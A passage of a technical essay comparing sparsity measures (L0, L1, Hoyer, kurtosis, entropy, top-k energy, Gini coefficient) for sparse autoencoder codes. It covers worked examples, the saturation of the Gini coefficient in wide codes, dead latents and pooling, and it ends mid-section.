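In code A, two latents share the activation equally. Code B has one strong latent and three weak ones, and code C has one strong latent and seven faint ones. A has the fewest active latents, but C has the highest Gini coefficient. The Lorenz curves of every pair cross, so Hurley and Rickard's six criteria do not determine which code is sparsest.

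### L0 and L1

L0 is 2 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. Its main advantage is that it equals the number of latents a person must look up to explain an input from its code. The designer of a TopK SAE can also choose L0 in advance, whereas an L1 penalty controls it only indirectly. L0 is the only measure discussed here that does not depend on the lengths of the SAE's decoder directions.

However, L0 gives an activation of 0.1 the same weight as one of 10. The seven faint latents in C hold less than 7% of the activation but account for seven eighths of the count. Hurley and Rickard consider L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data and describe the common remedy of counting only values above a threshold. The result then depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 reduces C's count from 8 to 1, making C the sparsest of the three, and a threshold of 1.5 leaves A with no active latents.

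Noise is less of a problem for SAEs, whose inactive latents are exactly zero. But L0 counts faint and strong activations equally, even though faint ones can be less meaningful. For example, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent was much less specific to Arabic script when it was barely active.

L1, the sum of the activations, is popular because it is easy to minimise. Its slope is the same for every positive activation, so a penalty on it keeps pushing small activations until they reach zero. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, and the input extends a distance $x$ along it. The SAE loss for that latent is $(x-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at

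$$z=\max\left(0,\;x-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the penalty sets an $x$ of 0.4 to zero, but it also shrinks an $x$ of 10 to 9.5. If the true values are those in B, the penalty produces [9.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0], which raises the Gini coefficient from 0.760 to 0.807 although the same four latents are active.

A more basic problem with L1 as a measure is that it changes with scale. L1 is 2 for A, 13 for B and 10.7 for C, so A appears to be the sparsest. Multiplying A by 10 raises its L1 to 20 and makes it appear the least sparse, although its activation is still divided in the same proportions.

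### Ratios of norms

Dividing one norm by another removes the effect of scale. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and $L_1/L_2$ ranges from 1 when one latent has all the activation to $\sqrt N$ when all $N$ are equally active. The Hoyer measure reverses this ratio and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Hoyer}(c)=\frac{\sqrt N-\lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt N-1}$$

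The Hoyer measure is 0.77 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.96 for C. Hoyer introduced it in 2004 in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, for a method that approximates a table of non-negative data as the product of two smaller tables. His program could fix both the L1 and L2 norms to produce factors with any chosen degree of sparseness. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes the operation as finding, among vectors with the target value, the one closest to a given vector. A designer can therefore set the Hoyer measure directly, as TopK sets L0.

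The Hoyer measure can also serve as a training penalty. *DeepHoyer* (2019) compares it with L1, which is minimized only when every activation is zero. The Hoyer penalty, much like L0, has its minima along the axes, where a single unit is active. Because the penalty does not depend on scale, the network cannot reduce it by shrinking every activation by the same factor.

Code C illustrates the main objection, because its Hoyer value is close to the maximum even though all its latents are active. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer measure for its scale invariance but describes it as arguably a measure of skewness (how lopsided the values are) rather than sparsity.

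Neuroscientists use a closely related quantity, Treves–Rolls sparseness, which is the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response:

$$a=\frac{\left(\frac1N\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\frac1N\sum_i c_i^2}$$

This ratio runs from $1/N$ for a single active unit to 1 for equal activity, so a high value means a dense code. Many authors report $1-a$ instead. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* does so for single neurons, using 10-millisecond time bins. The Vinje–Gallant formula divides $1-a$ by $1-1/N$, so the maximum is 1 for a code of any length.

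All of these measures depend on one underlying number, the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}=\left(\frac{\lVert c\rVert_1}{\lVert c\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

If $k$ latents are equally active and the rest are zero, PR is exactly $k$. It is 2 for A, 1.64 for B and 1.14 for C. Substituting it into the other formulas gives

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{N},\qquad \text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt N-\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}{\sqrt N-1},\qquad \text{PQ Index}=1-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{N}}$$

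where the PQ Index has $p=1$ and $q=2$. For codes of the same length, all four measures therefore produce the same ranking. If a study of a single SAE finds the same trend in Hoyer and Treves–Rolls sparseness for individual codes, the second result adds no independent support to the first.

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound used to study how many of a network's weights can be removed. Applied to a code, with $p=1$ and $q=2$, the bound implies that any group of latents holding a share $s$ of the activation must contain at least $s^2\times\mathrm{PR}$ latents, where PR is the participation ratio. In B, one latent holds 77% of the activation, and the bound gives a minimum of 0.97, close to the true count of 1. For all of the activation, it gives a minimum of 1.64, but the true count is 4, so PR is a poor guide to how many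 weak latents a code contains.

*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) describes the same gap between two measures of neural activity. If many units have small but non-zero activity, activity sparseness (the share of inactive units) is low, while population sparseness can be close to 1. In C, for example, no latent is inactive, but $1-a$ is 0.86, close to its maximum of 0.875.

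### Kurtosis and the study of vision

Kurtosis became a measure of sparsity through research on vision, notably by David Field and Bruno Olshausen, who studied codes for natural images. It is the average fourth power of the values after subtracting their mean $\bar c$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$K=\frac1N\sum_i\left(\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The outputs of an image filter are positive and negative values centred near zero, so a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3, is a natural baseline for them. Sparse responses have a sharp peak at zero, heavy tails and a kurtosis well above 3. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* subtracts 3 from the kurtosis, so positive values mean heavier tails than a Gaussian's.

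The Gaussian is a much less natural baseline for an SAE, whose activations are never negative and mostly zero. A has a kurtosis of 2.33, which makes it less sparse than a Gaussian by this measure, although three quarters of its latents are inactive. Because kurtosis subtracts the mean, it also cannot distinguish a code with one active latent from a code with one *inactive* latent. The codes [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] both have a kurtosis of 6.14.

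Hurley and Rickard avoid this problem by not subtracting the mean. Their version, with the factor $N$ that Pastor and colleagues include, is

$$N\kappa_4=N\,\frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis is 4.00 for A, 7.54 for B and 7.99 for C. The fraction in its formula is the reciprocal of the participation ratio of the *squared* activations, and squaring gives the strongest latent even more weight. In B, that latent contributes 10,000 of the numerator's 10,003.

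The choice of formula can matter less than whether a researcher applies it to one neuron's responses across many stimuli (lifetime sparseness, or selectivity) or to a whole population's responses to one stimulus (population sparseness). Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) observe that earlier studies had treated the two as interchangeable, and credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out the distinction. Willmore and Tolhurst measured several biologically inspired codes both ways. Their three measures of population sparseness (kurtosis, Treves–Rolls sparseness and activity sparseness) agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Codes that resembled the responses of visual neurons had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness.

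The codes with the highest population sparseness came from principal components, the directions along which images vary most. This is probably because the same few components carry most of the variation in every image, so each row is sparse but the active units hardly change from one row to the next. None of the per-input measures can detect this, but Willmore and Tolhurst had a separate measure for it, called dispersal. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* explains that dispersal is computed by measuring how much each filter's responses vary across the images, dividing by the largest such value and sorting the results. The code is compact if only a few filters have values near 1, and dispersed if many do.

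### Entropy and top-k energy

Entropy starts from each latent's share of the total, $p_i=c_i/\sum_j c_j$, which is its dominance:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

$H$ measures the uncertainty about which latent a randomly chosen unit of activation came from, so a lower value means a sparser code. The entropy is 0.37 for C, 0.69 for A and 0.79 for B. C is again the sparsest, but B is now the least sparse because its three weak latents together hold 23% of the activation. Computing the shares from squared activations instead reduces B's entropy to 0.16 and leaves A's at 0.69, which reverses their order. A paper that reports entropy therefore needs to state whether it computed the shares from activations or their squares.

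In *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) analyse negative entropy, a version of entropy that increases with sparsity. It equals $\ln N-H$, which economists call the Theil index of inequality. They use such measures to detect faults in machine bearings from bursts of vibration. In a test that ran one bearing until it failed, they found that kurtosis, negative entropy and the Gini coefficient all reflected its decline to some extent, but fluctuated heavily instead of changing steadily. They also tested the smoothness index, which is the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. It would be useless for an SAE, because a single inactive latent makes the geometric mean zero.

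Top-k energy is the share of the squared activation held by the largest $k$ per cent of the units. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the final hidden states of language models, where L0 has little use because inactive units are not set to exactly zero. The paper reports that harder tasks produced sparser states. In Qwen2.5-7B, top-10% energy, the Hoyer measure and a third measure each correlated with the difficulty level of maths problems at more than 0.89 in absolute value. The trend is clear across a dataset but noisy for individual problems.

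The same paper's appendix illustrates the problem with L1. Its mathematical account of training treats the hidden state as sparser when its average magnitude is smaller. Early in training, weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) lowers this average by shrinking the features. But shrinking every unit by the same factor would lower it too, without concentrating the activation. The experiments with top-k energy are stronger evidence because scale cancels out in that measure.

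The weakness of top-k energy is that the result depends on $k$. In a code of eight latents, the top 12.5% is one latent and the top 25% is two. With one latent, C is the sparsest and A is the least sparse. With two, A has a perfect score of 1 and B is the least sparse.

### Which question each ranking answers

In the table of results, sparser codes have lower L0, L1, PR and entropy, and higher values of every other measure.

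| Measure | A | B | C | Sparsest to least sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | A, B, C |
| L1 | 2 | 13 | 10.7 | A, C, B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.810 | C, B, A |
| Hoyer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.96 | C, B, A |
| Treves–Rolls, as $1-a$ | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | C, B, A |
| Participation ratio | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.14 | C, B, A |
| Kurtosis, as $N\kappa_4$ | 4.00 | 7.54 | 7.99 | C, B, A |
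| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.37 | C, A, B |
| Top-k energy, one latent | 0.500 | 0.971 | 0.999 | C, B, A |
| Top-k energy, two latents | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.999 | A, C, B |

L0 counts the latents a person must look up to account for the whole code. Top-k energy measures how much of the squared activation is retained if the person looks up only the k largest. The Gini coefficient compares every latent with every other, so it describes how unequal the whole code is. The norm ratios and kurtosis mostly reflect whether a few latents outweigh the rest.

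Several of these measures belong to a single family, which makes the disagreement between them easier to understand. For any order $q\ge0$ other than 1, define the effective number of active latents as

$$D_q=\left(\sum_{i:\,p_i>0}p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $q=0$ this is L0, and at $q=2$ it is the participation ratio. It approaches $e^H$ as $q$ approaches 1, and 1 divided by the largest dominance as $q$ goes to infinity. Increasing $q$ gives weak latents less weight.

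| Code | $q=0$ | $q\to1$ | $q=2$ | $q\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| C | 8 | 1.45 | 1.14 | 1.07 |

A has two effective latents at every order because its active latents have equal activations. C becomes sparser than A between orders 0 and 1, and B becomes sparser than A between orders 1 and 2. Choosing a measure from this family therefore means deciding how much a weak activation should count. That depends on whether weak activations in the particular SAE carry meaning, which can't be determined from a formula.

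### How the rivals fare on the six criteria

The next table lists the alternatives to the Gini coefficient as Hurley and Rickard define them. Each measure is meant to increase with sparsity, so they count zeros for L0 and put a minus sign in front of L1. They also omit the factor $N$ from kurtosis.

| Measure | Criteria it passes | One that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| L0, as the number of zeros | Scaling, Babies | Robin Hood: [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] both have one zero |
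| $-L_1$ | Rising Tide | Scaling: doubling [0, 1, 3, 5] changes it from −9 to −18 |
| $L_2/L_1$ | Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide, Bill Gates | Babies: it is 0.657 for [0, 1, 3, 5] with or without two more zeros |
| Hoyer | All except Cloning | Cloning: a second copy of [0, 1, 3, 5] lowers it from 0.479 to 0.370 |
| Kurtosis, $\kappa_4$ | Scaling, Rising Tide, Bill Gates | Robin Hood: it rises from 0.656 for [0.3, 1, 2] to 0.659 for [0.31, 0.99, 2] |
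| Entropy, $H_S$ | Scaling | Robin Hood: it rises from 1.38 for [0, 1, 3, 5] to 1.93 for [0, 2, 3, 4] |

This table corrects two of their verdicts. They list $L_2/L_1$ as failing Rising Tide, a mistake discussed above, and $H_S$ as failing Scaling. But they define $H_S$ using each squared value divided by the sum of the squares, so multiplying the whole list by a constant does not change $H_S$.

Many of the failures come from how the measures are scaled, not from the ideas behind them. Kurtosis is the clearest case. Without the factor $N$, a second copy of [0, 1, 3, 5] halves its value from 0.577 to 0.289, and adding zeros has no effect. With the factor restored, the value is 2.31 for one copy or two, and adding two zeros raises it to 3.46, so kurtosis passes Cloning and Babies. Similarly, using the *proportion* of zeros makes L0 pass Cloning, and multiplying $L_2/L_1$ by $\sqrt N$ makes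 it pass all six criteria. Diao and colleagues explain that the power of the vector's length in the PQ Index has the same purpose. The Hoyer measure fails Cloning only because its formula uses $\sqrt N$ differently, to fix the end points at 0 and 1. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* dismisses this failure as not crucial.

The entropy result is partly due to the sign of $H_S$. $H_S$ is twice the entropy of the squared shares, so it falls as a code becomes sparser, although Hurley and Rickard intended all their measures to rise. Negative entropy corrects the sign and adjusts for length. Cao and colleagues show that it passes Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Cloning, but their text and their table disagree about the other two criteria. Hurley and Rickard's theorems imply that it passes both, so negative entropy passes all six, as do the Gini coefficient and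 the pq-mean.

Kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion however it is rescaled. Moving 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3 in [0.3, 1, 2] lowers the sum of squares from 5.09 to 5.08, so the square of the 2 makes up a larger share of that sum and kurtosis rises. Top-k energy fails for the same reason. With $k = 1$, changing [10, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] to [10, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] raises top-k energy from 0.917 to 0.952, although the code has become more equal.

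Whether kurtosis's failure here is a flaw depends on which quantity should be transferred between latents. Robin Hood transfers activation. If it transferred *squared* activation, kurtosis would pass, because kurtosis has the same form in squared activations as the reciprocal of the participation ratio has in activations. Squares are a reasonable choice in an SAE because, when the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of the decoder's weighted sum equals the sum of the squared activations. Each latent's squared activation is then its contribution to that squared length. Directions in a wide SAE overlap, however, so the equality holds only roughly.

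### Two numerical experiments

Kurtosis was among the measures that converged in Hurley and Rickard's Poisson test. If they used the formula in their table, which lacks the factor $N$, this is weaker evidence for kurtosis than it seems, because the measure is then roughly $1.73/N$ for this distribution and converges to zero as $N$ grows. It would do the same for any distribution with a finite fourth moment, however sparse. With the factor restored, kurtosis converges to about 1.73, a value that describes the distribution.

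In the second experiment, Hurley and Rickard kept the number of values fixed and made each one 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, so the list becomes sparser as $p$ rises. Every measure rose in some form except $H_S$, whose sign is reversed. Kurtosis hardly moved until the list was already very sparse, then rose steeply. They consider this a concern for anyone using kurtosis to optimise sparsity, since it gives little indication of progress until late.

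The formulas show why. If $k$ of the $N$ values are 1 and the rest are 0, kurtosis in their version is $1/k$, the Gini coefficient is $1-k/N$ and the Hoyer measure is $(\sqrt N-\sqrt k)/(\sqrt N-1)$. For a list of 1,000 values, they give:

| Non-zero values | Kurtosis, $\kappa_4$ | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.302 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.706 | 0.900 |
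| 10 | 0.100 | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |

All three measures rank these lists in the same order as L0, but they are sensitive to different parts of the range. Reducing the number of non-zero values from 1,000 to 100 covers 90% of the Gini scale and less than 1% of the kurtosis scale. Reducing it from 10 to 1 raises kurtosis by 0.9 and the Gini coefficient by only 0.009. A wide SAE with a low L0 operates at this sparse end, where kurtosis changes much more than the Gini coefficient.

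## What the Gini coefficient can and cannot resolve in very wide codes

In an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, only a few dozen or a few hundred are nonzero on any one input. The zeros largely determine the Gini coefficient, and a short derivation shows how little the nonzero values can change it.

### Active and inactive latents in the formula

Suppose that $k$ of a code's $N$ latents are active. Hurley and Rickard's formula multiplies each latent's share of the activation by a weight that depends on its position in the sorted list. The inactive latents come first and add nothing, because their shares are zero. The active latents fill the last $k$ positions. The one that ranks $j$th among them, counting up from the weakest, is in position $N-k+j$ of the whole list, so its weight is

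$$\frac{N-(N-k+j)+\frac12}{N}=\frac{k-j+\frac12}{N}=\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{k-j+\frac12}{k}$$

The last fraction is the weight that the latent would have in a code made up of the active latents alone. Every weight is therefore smaller by the same factor, $k/N$, and the formula becomes

$$G=1-\frac{k}{N}\,(1-G_{\text{active}})$$

where $G_{\text{active}}$ is the Gini coefficient of the active latents. In [0, 1, 3, 5], for example, the active latents are [1, 3, 5] and have a coefficient of 0.296. The whole code then has a coefficient of $1-\frac34\times0.704=0.472$, as before.

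$G_{\text{active}}$ is 0 when the active latents are equally strong, and it stays below $1-1/k$ however unequal they are. The coefficient of the whole code therefore lies between $1-k/N$ and $1-1/N$. In a wide code, both limits are very close to 1.

### A fourfold change in the third decimal

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, at five levels of L0, to compare them with partly random baselines. The table gives the Gini coefficients that the formula implies for codes of this size, first when the active latents are equally strong and then when $G_{\text{active}}$ is 0.5.

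| L0 | $G$ if $G_{\text{active}}=0$ | $G$ if $G_{\text{active}}=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.9989 | 0.9995 |
| 115 | 0.9984 | 0.9992 |
| 160 | 0.9978 | 0.9989 |
| 225 | 0.9969 | 0.9985 |
| 320 | 0.9957 | 0.9978 |

With equal activations, a fourfold increase in L0 lowers the coefficient by only 0.0033. Rounded to two decimals, every entry would be 1.00. The bfloat16 format, which is common in machine learning, would round each entry to either 0.9961 or 1.

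Rounding removes even more information about the active latents. With an L0 of 80, a published coefficient of 0.999 is compatible with any $G_{\text{active}}$ from 0, where all 80 latents are equally strong, to 0.54, where some are much stronger than others.

Reporting more decimals would solve the rounding problem, since $1-G$ still changes by a factor of four when L0 does. But even an exact coefficient would not separate the number of active latents from how unequal their activations are. A code with 80 equally active latents has exactly the same coefficient as one with 160 active latents and a $G_{\text{active}}$ of 0.5.

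The Gini coefficient shows differences in sparsity more clearly in narrow codes than in wide ones. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, setting $k$ to 50, 100 or 200. If the active latents are equally strong, the coefficient falls from 0.988 to 0.951 in the narrowest SAE as $k$ rises from 50 to 200, but only from 0.9992 to 0.9969 in the widest. The coefficient is also limited for comparing codes of different widths, because it treats sparsity as the proportion of latents that are active rather than the number.

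A value near 1 is also weak evidence about the quality of the latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, of which an average of 34 are present in each sample. A perfect code for these data, with one latent per feature, would have an average Gini coefficient of at least 0.9979, but so would any other code of the same width and L0, however badly its latents matched the features.

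### Dead latents raise the coefficient

Take a code of 4,000 latents in which 40 are active and $G_{\text{active}}$ is 0.4. Its Gini coefficient is

$$1-\frac{40}{4000}\times0.6=0.994$$

Now add 4,000 latents that never activate. The SAE has learned nothing and its reconstructions are the same, but the coefficient rises to

$$1-\frac{40}{8000}\times0.6=0.997$$

Doubling a code's width by adding zeros raises its Gini coefficient by the same amount as halving the number of active latents in the original code while keeping $G_{\text{active}}$ fixed. The increase from widening follows from the Babies criterion, which requires sparsity to rise with every added zero.

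More generally, if a fraction $d$ of the latents are dead, then

$$1-G=(1-d)(1-G_{\text{live}})$$

where $G_{\text{live}}$ is the coefficient without the dead latents. Zhang and Wang cite an SAE from the AI company Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Counting the dead latents there would reduce $1-G$ to about 35% of its value for the live ones.

Leaving out dead latents is the obvious remedy, but it can distort comparisons in a different way. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK with their adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), which adds an L2 penalty and gives each latent its own L1 penalty. They trained both on the language model Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 latents and without the usual countermeasures against dead latents. At an L0 of about 128, 80.3% of the TopK latents were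 dead, compared with 39.3% for the AEN-SAE.

If the active latents were equally strong, both SAEs would have a coefficient of 0.9990 with all latents included, so the coefficient would not reflect the large difference in the number of dead latents. Without the dead latents, it would be 0.9951 for TopK and 0.9984 for the AEN-SAE. TopK would then look less sparse only because it has fewer live latents, even though the two SAEs activate almost the same number of latents per input.

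Leaving out dead latents also makes the result depend on the researcher's definition of "dead" and on the sample of text, which made a large difference for Paulo and colleagues' SAE. *SynthSAEBench* avoids the problem by reporting L0 and the number of dead latents separately.

### Scale and axes

The Gini coefficient also depends on the lengths of the decoder directions, as the rescaling of [0, 1, 3, 5] showed. In a ReLU SAE, multiplying one latent's activation by 9 and dividing its direction by 9 can turn activations of (1, 1) into (9, 1). The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.4 and the first latent's dominance from 50% to 90%. The same change is possible in a TopK SAE if the rescaling happens after the SAE selects the $k$ largest latents, since rescaling earlier could change which latents it keeps.

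Rescaling the latents barely changes $G$ in a wide code. With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 80, $G$ stays between 0.9989 and 0.99999 under any rescaling, but $G_{\text{active}}$ can take almost any value between 0 and 1. Per-latent sparsity does not change, because rescaling multiplies every value in a latent's column by the same factor, which does not affect the Gini coefficient.

If every decoder direction has length 1, a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, which gives different codes a common unit for comparison. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale the decoder directions after every training step, whereas *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes rescaling them once, after training. Rescaling after training also requires multiplying each activation by the old length of its direction to preserve the reconstruction. Fixing the lengths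 during training also prevents an SAE from reducing an L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions.

Fixing the lengths of the decoder vectors makes Gini coefficients comparable, but the unit is still a convention, and activation doesn't measure importance. A latent that adds a long vector to the reconstruction may affect the model's output much less than one that adds a short vector.

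Rotating the axes also changes the coefficient. Suppose two perpendicular decoder directions of length 1 have activations of (3, 4), which produce a vector of length 5. If the pair is rotated so that one direction points along that vector, activations of (5, 0) produce the same vector. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.071 to 0.5, the maximum for two latents. The number of active latents (L0) falls from 2 to 1, whereas rescaling leaves it unchanged.

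The effect can be dramatic in many dimensions. If the axes point in random directions, the coordinates of any fixed vector in a space of thousands of dimensions are approximately Gaussian. Their magnitudes have a Gini coefficient of about

$$\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$$

If a code has a single active latent, its Gini coefficient is close to 1, but a random rotation would lower it to about 0.414. The coefficient therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the vector. SAE training searches for axes on which activations are sparse, so a high coefficient mainly confirms that training found them. It does not show that the network uses those axes.

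### Separating the number of latents from their inequality

Reporting $G_{\text{active}}$ beside L0 avoids both saturation and the effect of dead latents. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also pairs the Gini coefficient with a second measure. It uses the coefficient to measure how unevenly an SAE's code responds to a set of transformations, and reports the size of the weakest responses beside it, because a low coefficient alone could mean that every response is equally weak.

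The two figures would also help to interpret Zhang and Wang's finding that SAEs with lower L0 tended to have higher dominance. Sparsity and dominance were positively correlated in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture for GPT-2 Small. Part of this correlation is expected because dominance rises when fewer latents are active, even if the activation is just as evenly divided. Each of 80 equally active latents has a dominance of 1.25%, and each of 40 has 2.5%. If $G_{\text{active}}$ also rose as L0 fell, this would be evidence that the remaining latents had become more unequal.

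The main drawback of $G_{\text{active}}$ is its sensitivity to very faint activations. Four latents with activations [10, 1, 1, 1] have a $G_{\text{active}}$ of 0.519. Adding a fifth with an activation of 0.001 raises it to 0.615, even though the new latent contributes almost none of the total activation. $G_{\text{active}}$ is also uninformative when L0 is very low. It is always 0 for a single active latent, and its upper limit of $1-1/k$ changes noticeably with $k$ when $k$ is small.

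Another option is to multiply both sides of the identity by $N$:

$$N(1-G)=k\,(1-G_{\text{active}})$$

This quantity works as an effective number of active latents. It is 1 when a single latent has all the activation and $N$ when all $N$ are equally active, and dead latents have no effect on it. It is a rearrangement of the Gini formula, not an established measure with a literature of its own. It can also be written as

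$$N(1-G)=2\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,w_i-1$$

where $w_i$ is the dominance of the $i$th strongest latent. The sum is the average rank of a unit of activation, counting from the strongest latent down. For the codes A, B and C above, the effective count is 2.00, 1.92 and 1.52. The faint fifth latent that raised $G_{\text{active}}$ from 0.519 to 0.615 barely changes the effective count, which remains about 1.92.

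The effective count combines the number of active latents and their inequality in one figure, so it cannot distinguish 80 active latents with a $G_{\text{active}}$ of 0.5 from 40 equally active ones. It still depends on the lengths of the decoder directions, because it uses the sizes of the activations.

The effective count from the Gini coefficient is one of several possible effective counts. Suppose one latent has half of the activation and 79 others share the rest equally. The Gini count is 41, but the participation ratio is 3.95 and the count based on entropy, $e^H$, is 17.8. The Gini count is the largest because it gives the many weak latents more influence than the other two do.

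Zhang and Wang use a more direct version, which they call effective sparsity. For each input, they sort the latents by activation and count how many they need to reach 75% or 95% of the total. In the last example, the counts are 41 and 73. These counts are easy to interpret, since someone who looks up the 41 strongest latents has accounted for at least 75% of the activation. However, someone has to choose the percentage, and even when all 80 active latents are equally strong, the 75% count is only 60.

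### Averaging, pooling and adding up

A study normally reports one figure for many inputs, which it can compute in several ways. Averaging the Gini coefficient over inputs preserves its meaning as per-input sparsity. The average effective count is then $N(1 - \bar{G})$, where $\bar{G}$ is the average coefficient.

If L0 varies between inputs, as it does in a ReLU SAE, the average effective count generally can't be calculated from average L0 and average $G_{\text{active}}$. Suppose one input has 10 active latents with a $G_{\text{active}}$ of 0.2, and another has 150 with a $G_{\text{active}}$ of 0.6. Their effective counts are 8 and 60, with an average of 34. Using the average L0 of 80 and the average $G_{\text{active}}$ of 0.4 would instead give $80 \times (1 - 0.4) = 48$.

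Pooling puts the activations from all inputs into one long vector and computes a single coefficient. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks trained by reinforcement learning. But a pooled coefficient also reflects differences between inputs. The codes (1, 1) and (9, 9) each have a coefficient of 0, because the activation is shared evenly within each code. Pooled into (1, 1, 9, 9), they have a coefficient of 0.4.

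The simplicial embeddings in the paper's title partly avoid this problem. They divide a code into groups and scale the activations in each group to sum to 1, so every input has the same total activation. In ordinary codes, the total can vary between inputs and affect the pooled coefficient. Comparing pooled coefficients between the two kinds of code could therefore show a difference unrelated to how sparse the codes are on a typical input.

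It is also possible to add up each latent's activation over all inputs and compute the coefficient of the totals. This measures how evenly the SAE uses its latents across the data. For the table of four inputs and six latents at the start, the results are very different:

| Method | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Average over the four inputs | 0.728 |
| Average weighted by each input's total activation | 0.731 |
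| All 24 activations pooled | 0.747 |
| Total activation of each latent | 0.321 |

The pooled coefficient is never lower than the weighted average. The weakest half of all the activations adds up to no more than the weakest halves of the separate rows combined, and the same is true of any other fraction, so the pooled Lorenz curve is never above the weighted average of the rows' curves. The coefficient of the totals is never higher than the weighted average, because differences between two latents on separate inputs can cancel when the activations are added. In the table, latents 1 to 4 take turns being active, and their totals are much more equal than their activations on any one input.

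These limits help to identify what a published coefficient describes. Published Gini values for SAEs are scarce, and Chaudhry and colleagues provide some for SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 70M. At an L0 of about 128, they report an average of 0.903 for TopK and 0.670 for the AEN-SAE across training runs with different random seeds. Neither can be an average over inputs or a pooled value, because both of those would be at least

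$$1-\frac{128}{4096}=0.969$$

The figures must therefore describe how the latents share activation across the dataset, which matches the paper's description of the coefficient as a statistic of feature utilisation. In the same comparison, the most heavily used 10% of latents accounted for 86.1% of the activation in TopK and 48.2% in the AEN-SAE.

The paper treats a *lower* coefficient as better here because it means the SAE uses more of its latents. This doesn't conflict with wanting sparse codes, because L0 was almost the same in both SAEs. TopK's effective count was 397, which means that it used its 4,096 latents about as unevenly as if 397 of them had shared all the activation equally. The AEN-SAE's effective count was 1,352.

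Dead latents explain very little of this difference. They made up 12.0% of the TopK SAE's latents and 3.1% of the AEN-SAE's, and removing them lowers the coefficients only to about 0.890 and 0.659. Most of the gap therefore comes from how unequally the SAEs use their live latents. The AEN-SAE used its latents more evenly but had a worse reconstruction, explaining 0.854 of the variance compared with 0.904 for the TopK SAE.

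The cause of the improvement is less clear. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute it to stronger penalties on highly active latents, but their formula gives those latents the weakest L1 penalties. The added L2 penalty is a more plausible explanation, because it is smaller when activation is spread across several similar latents than when it is concentrated in one.

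## What high Gini values have meant in studies of neural networks

Chaudhry and colleagues treat a high Gini coefficient as a flaw in an SAE because, in their comparison, it meant that a few latents held most of the activation across the dataset. Other researchers have linked high values to better learning, unfamiliar inputs or information stored in one place. These studies apply the same formula to different quantities, including activations, scores for words and the effects of an intervention. A high value shows only that a few of the numbers are much larger than the rest. Explaining why requires other evidence, and only some of these studies also test whether the concentrated quantity is interpretable.

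### Activations that the architecture makes sparse

Simplicial embeddings, the layers that scale each group of activations to sum to 1, do so with a softmax over the $V$ units in each of $L$ groups:

$$\tilde z_{\ell,v}=\frac{e^{z_{\ell,v}/\tau}}{\sum_{v'=1}^{V}e^{z_{\ell,v'}/\tau}}$$

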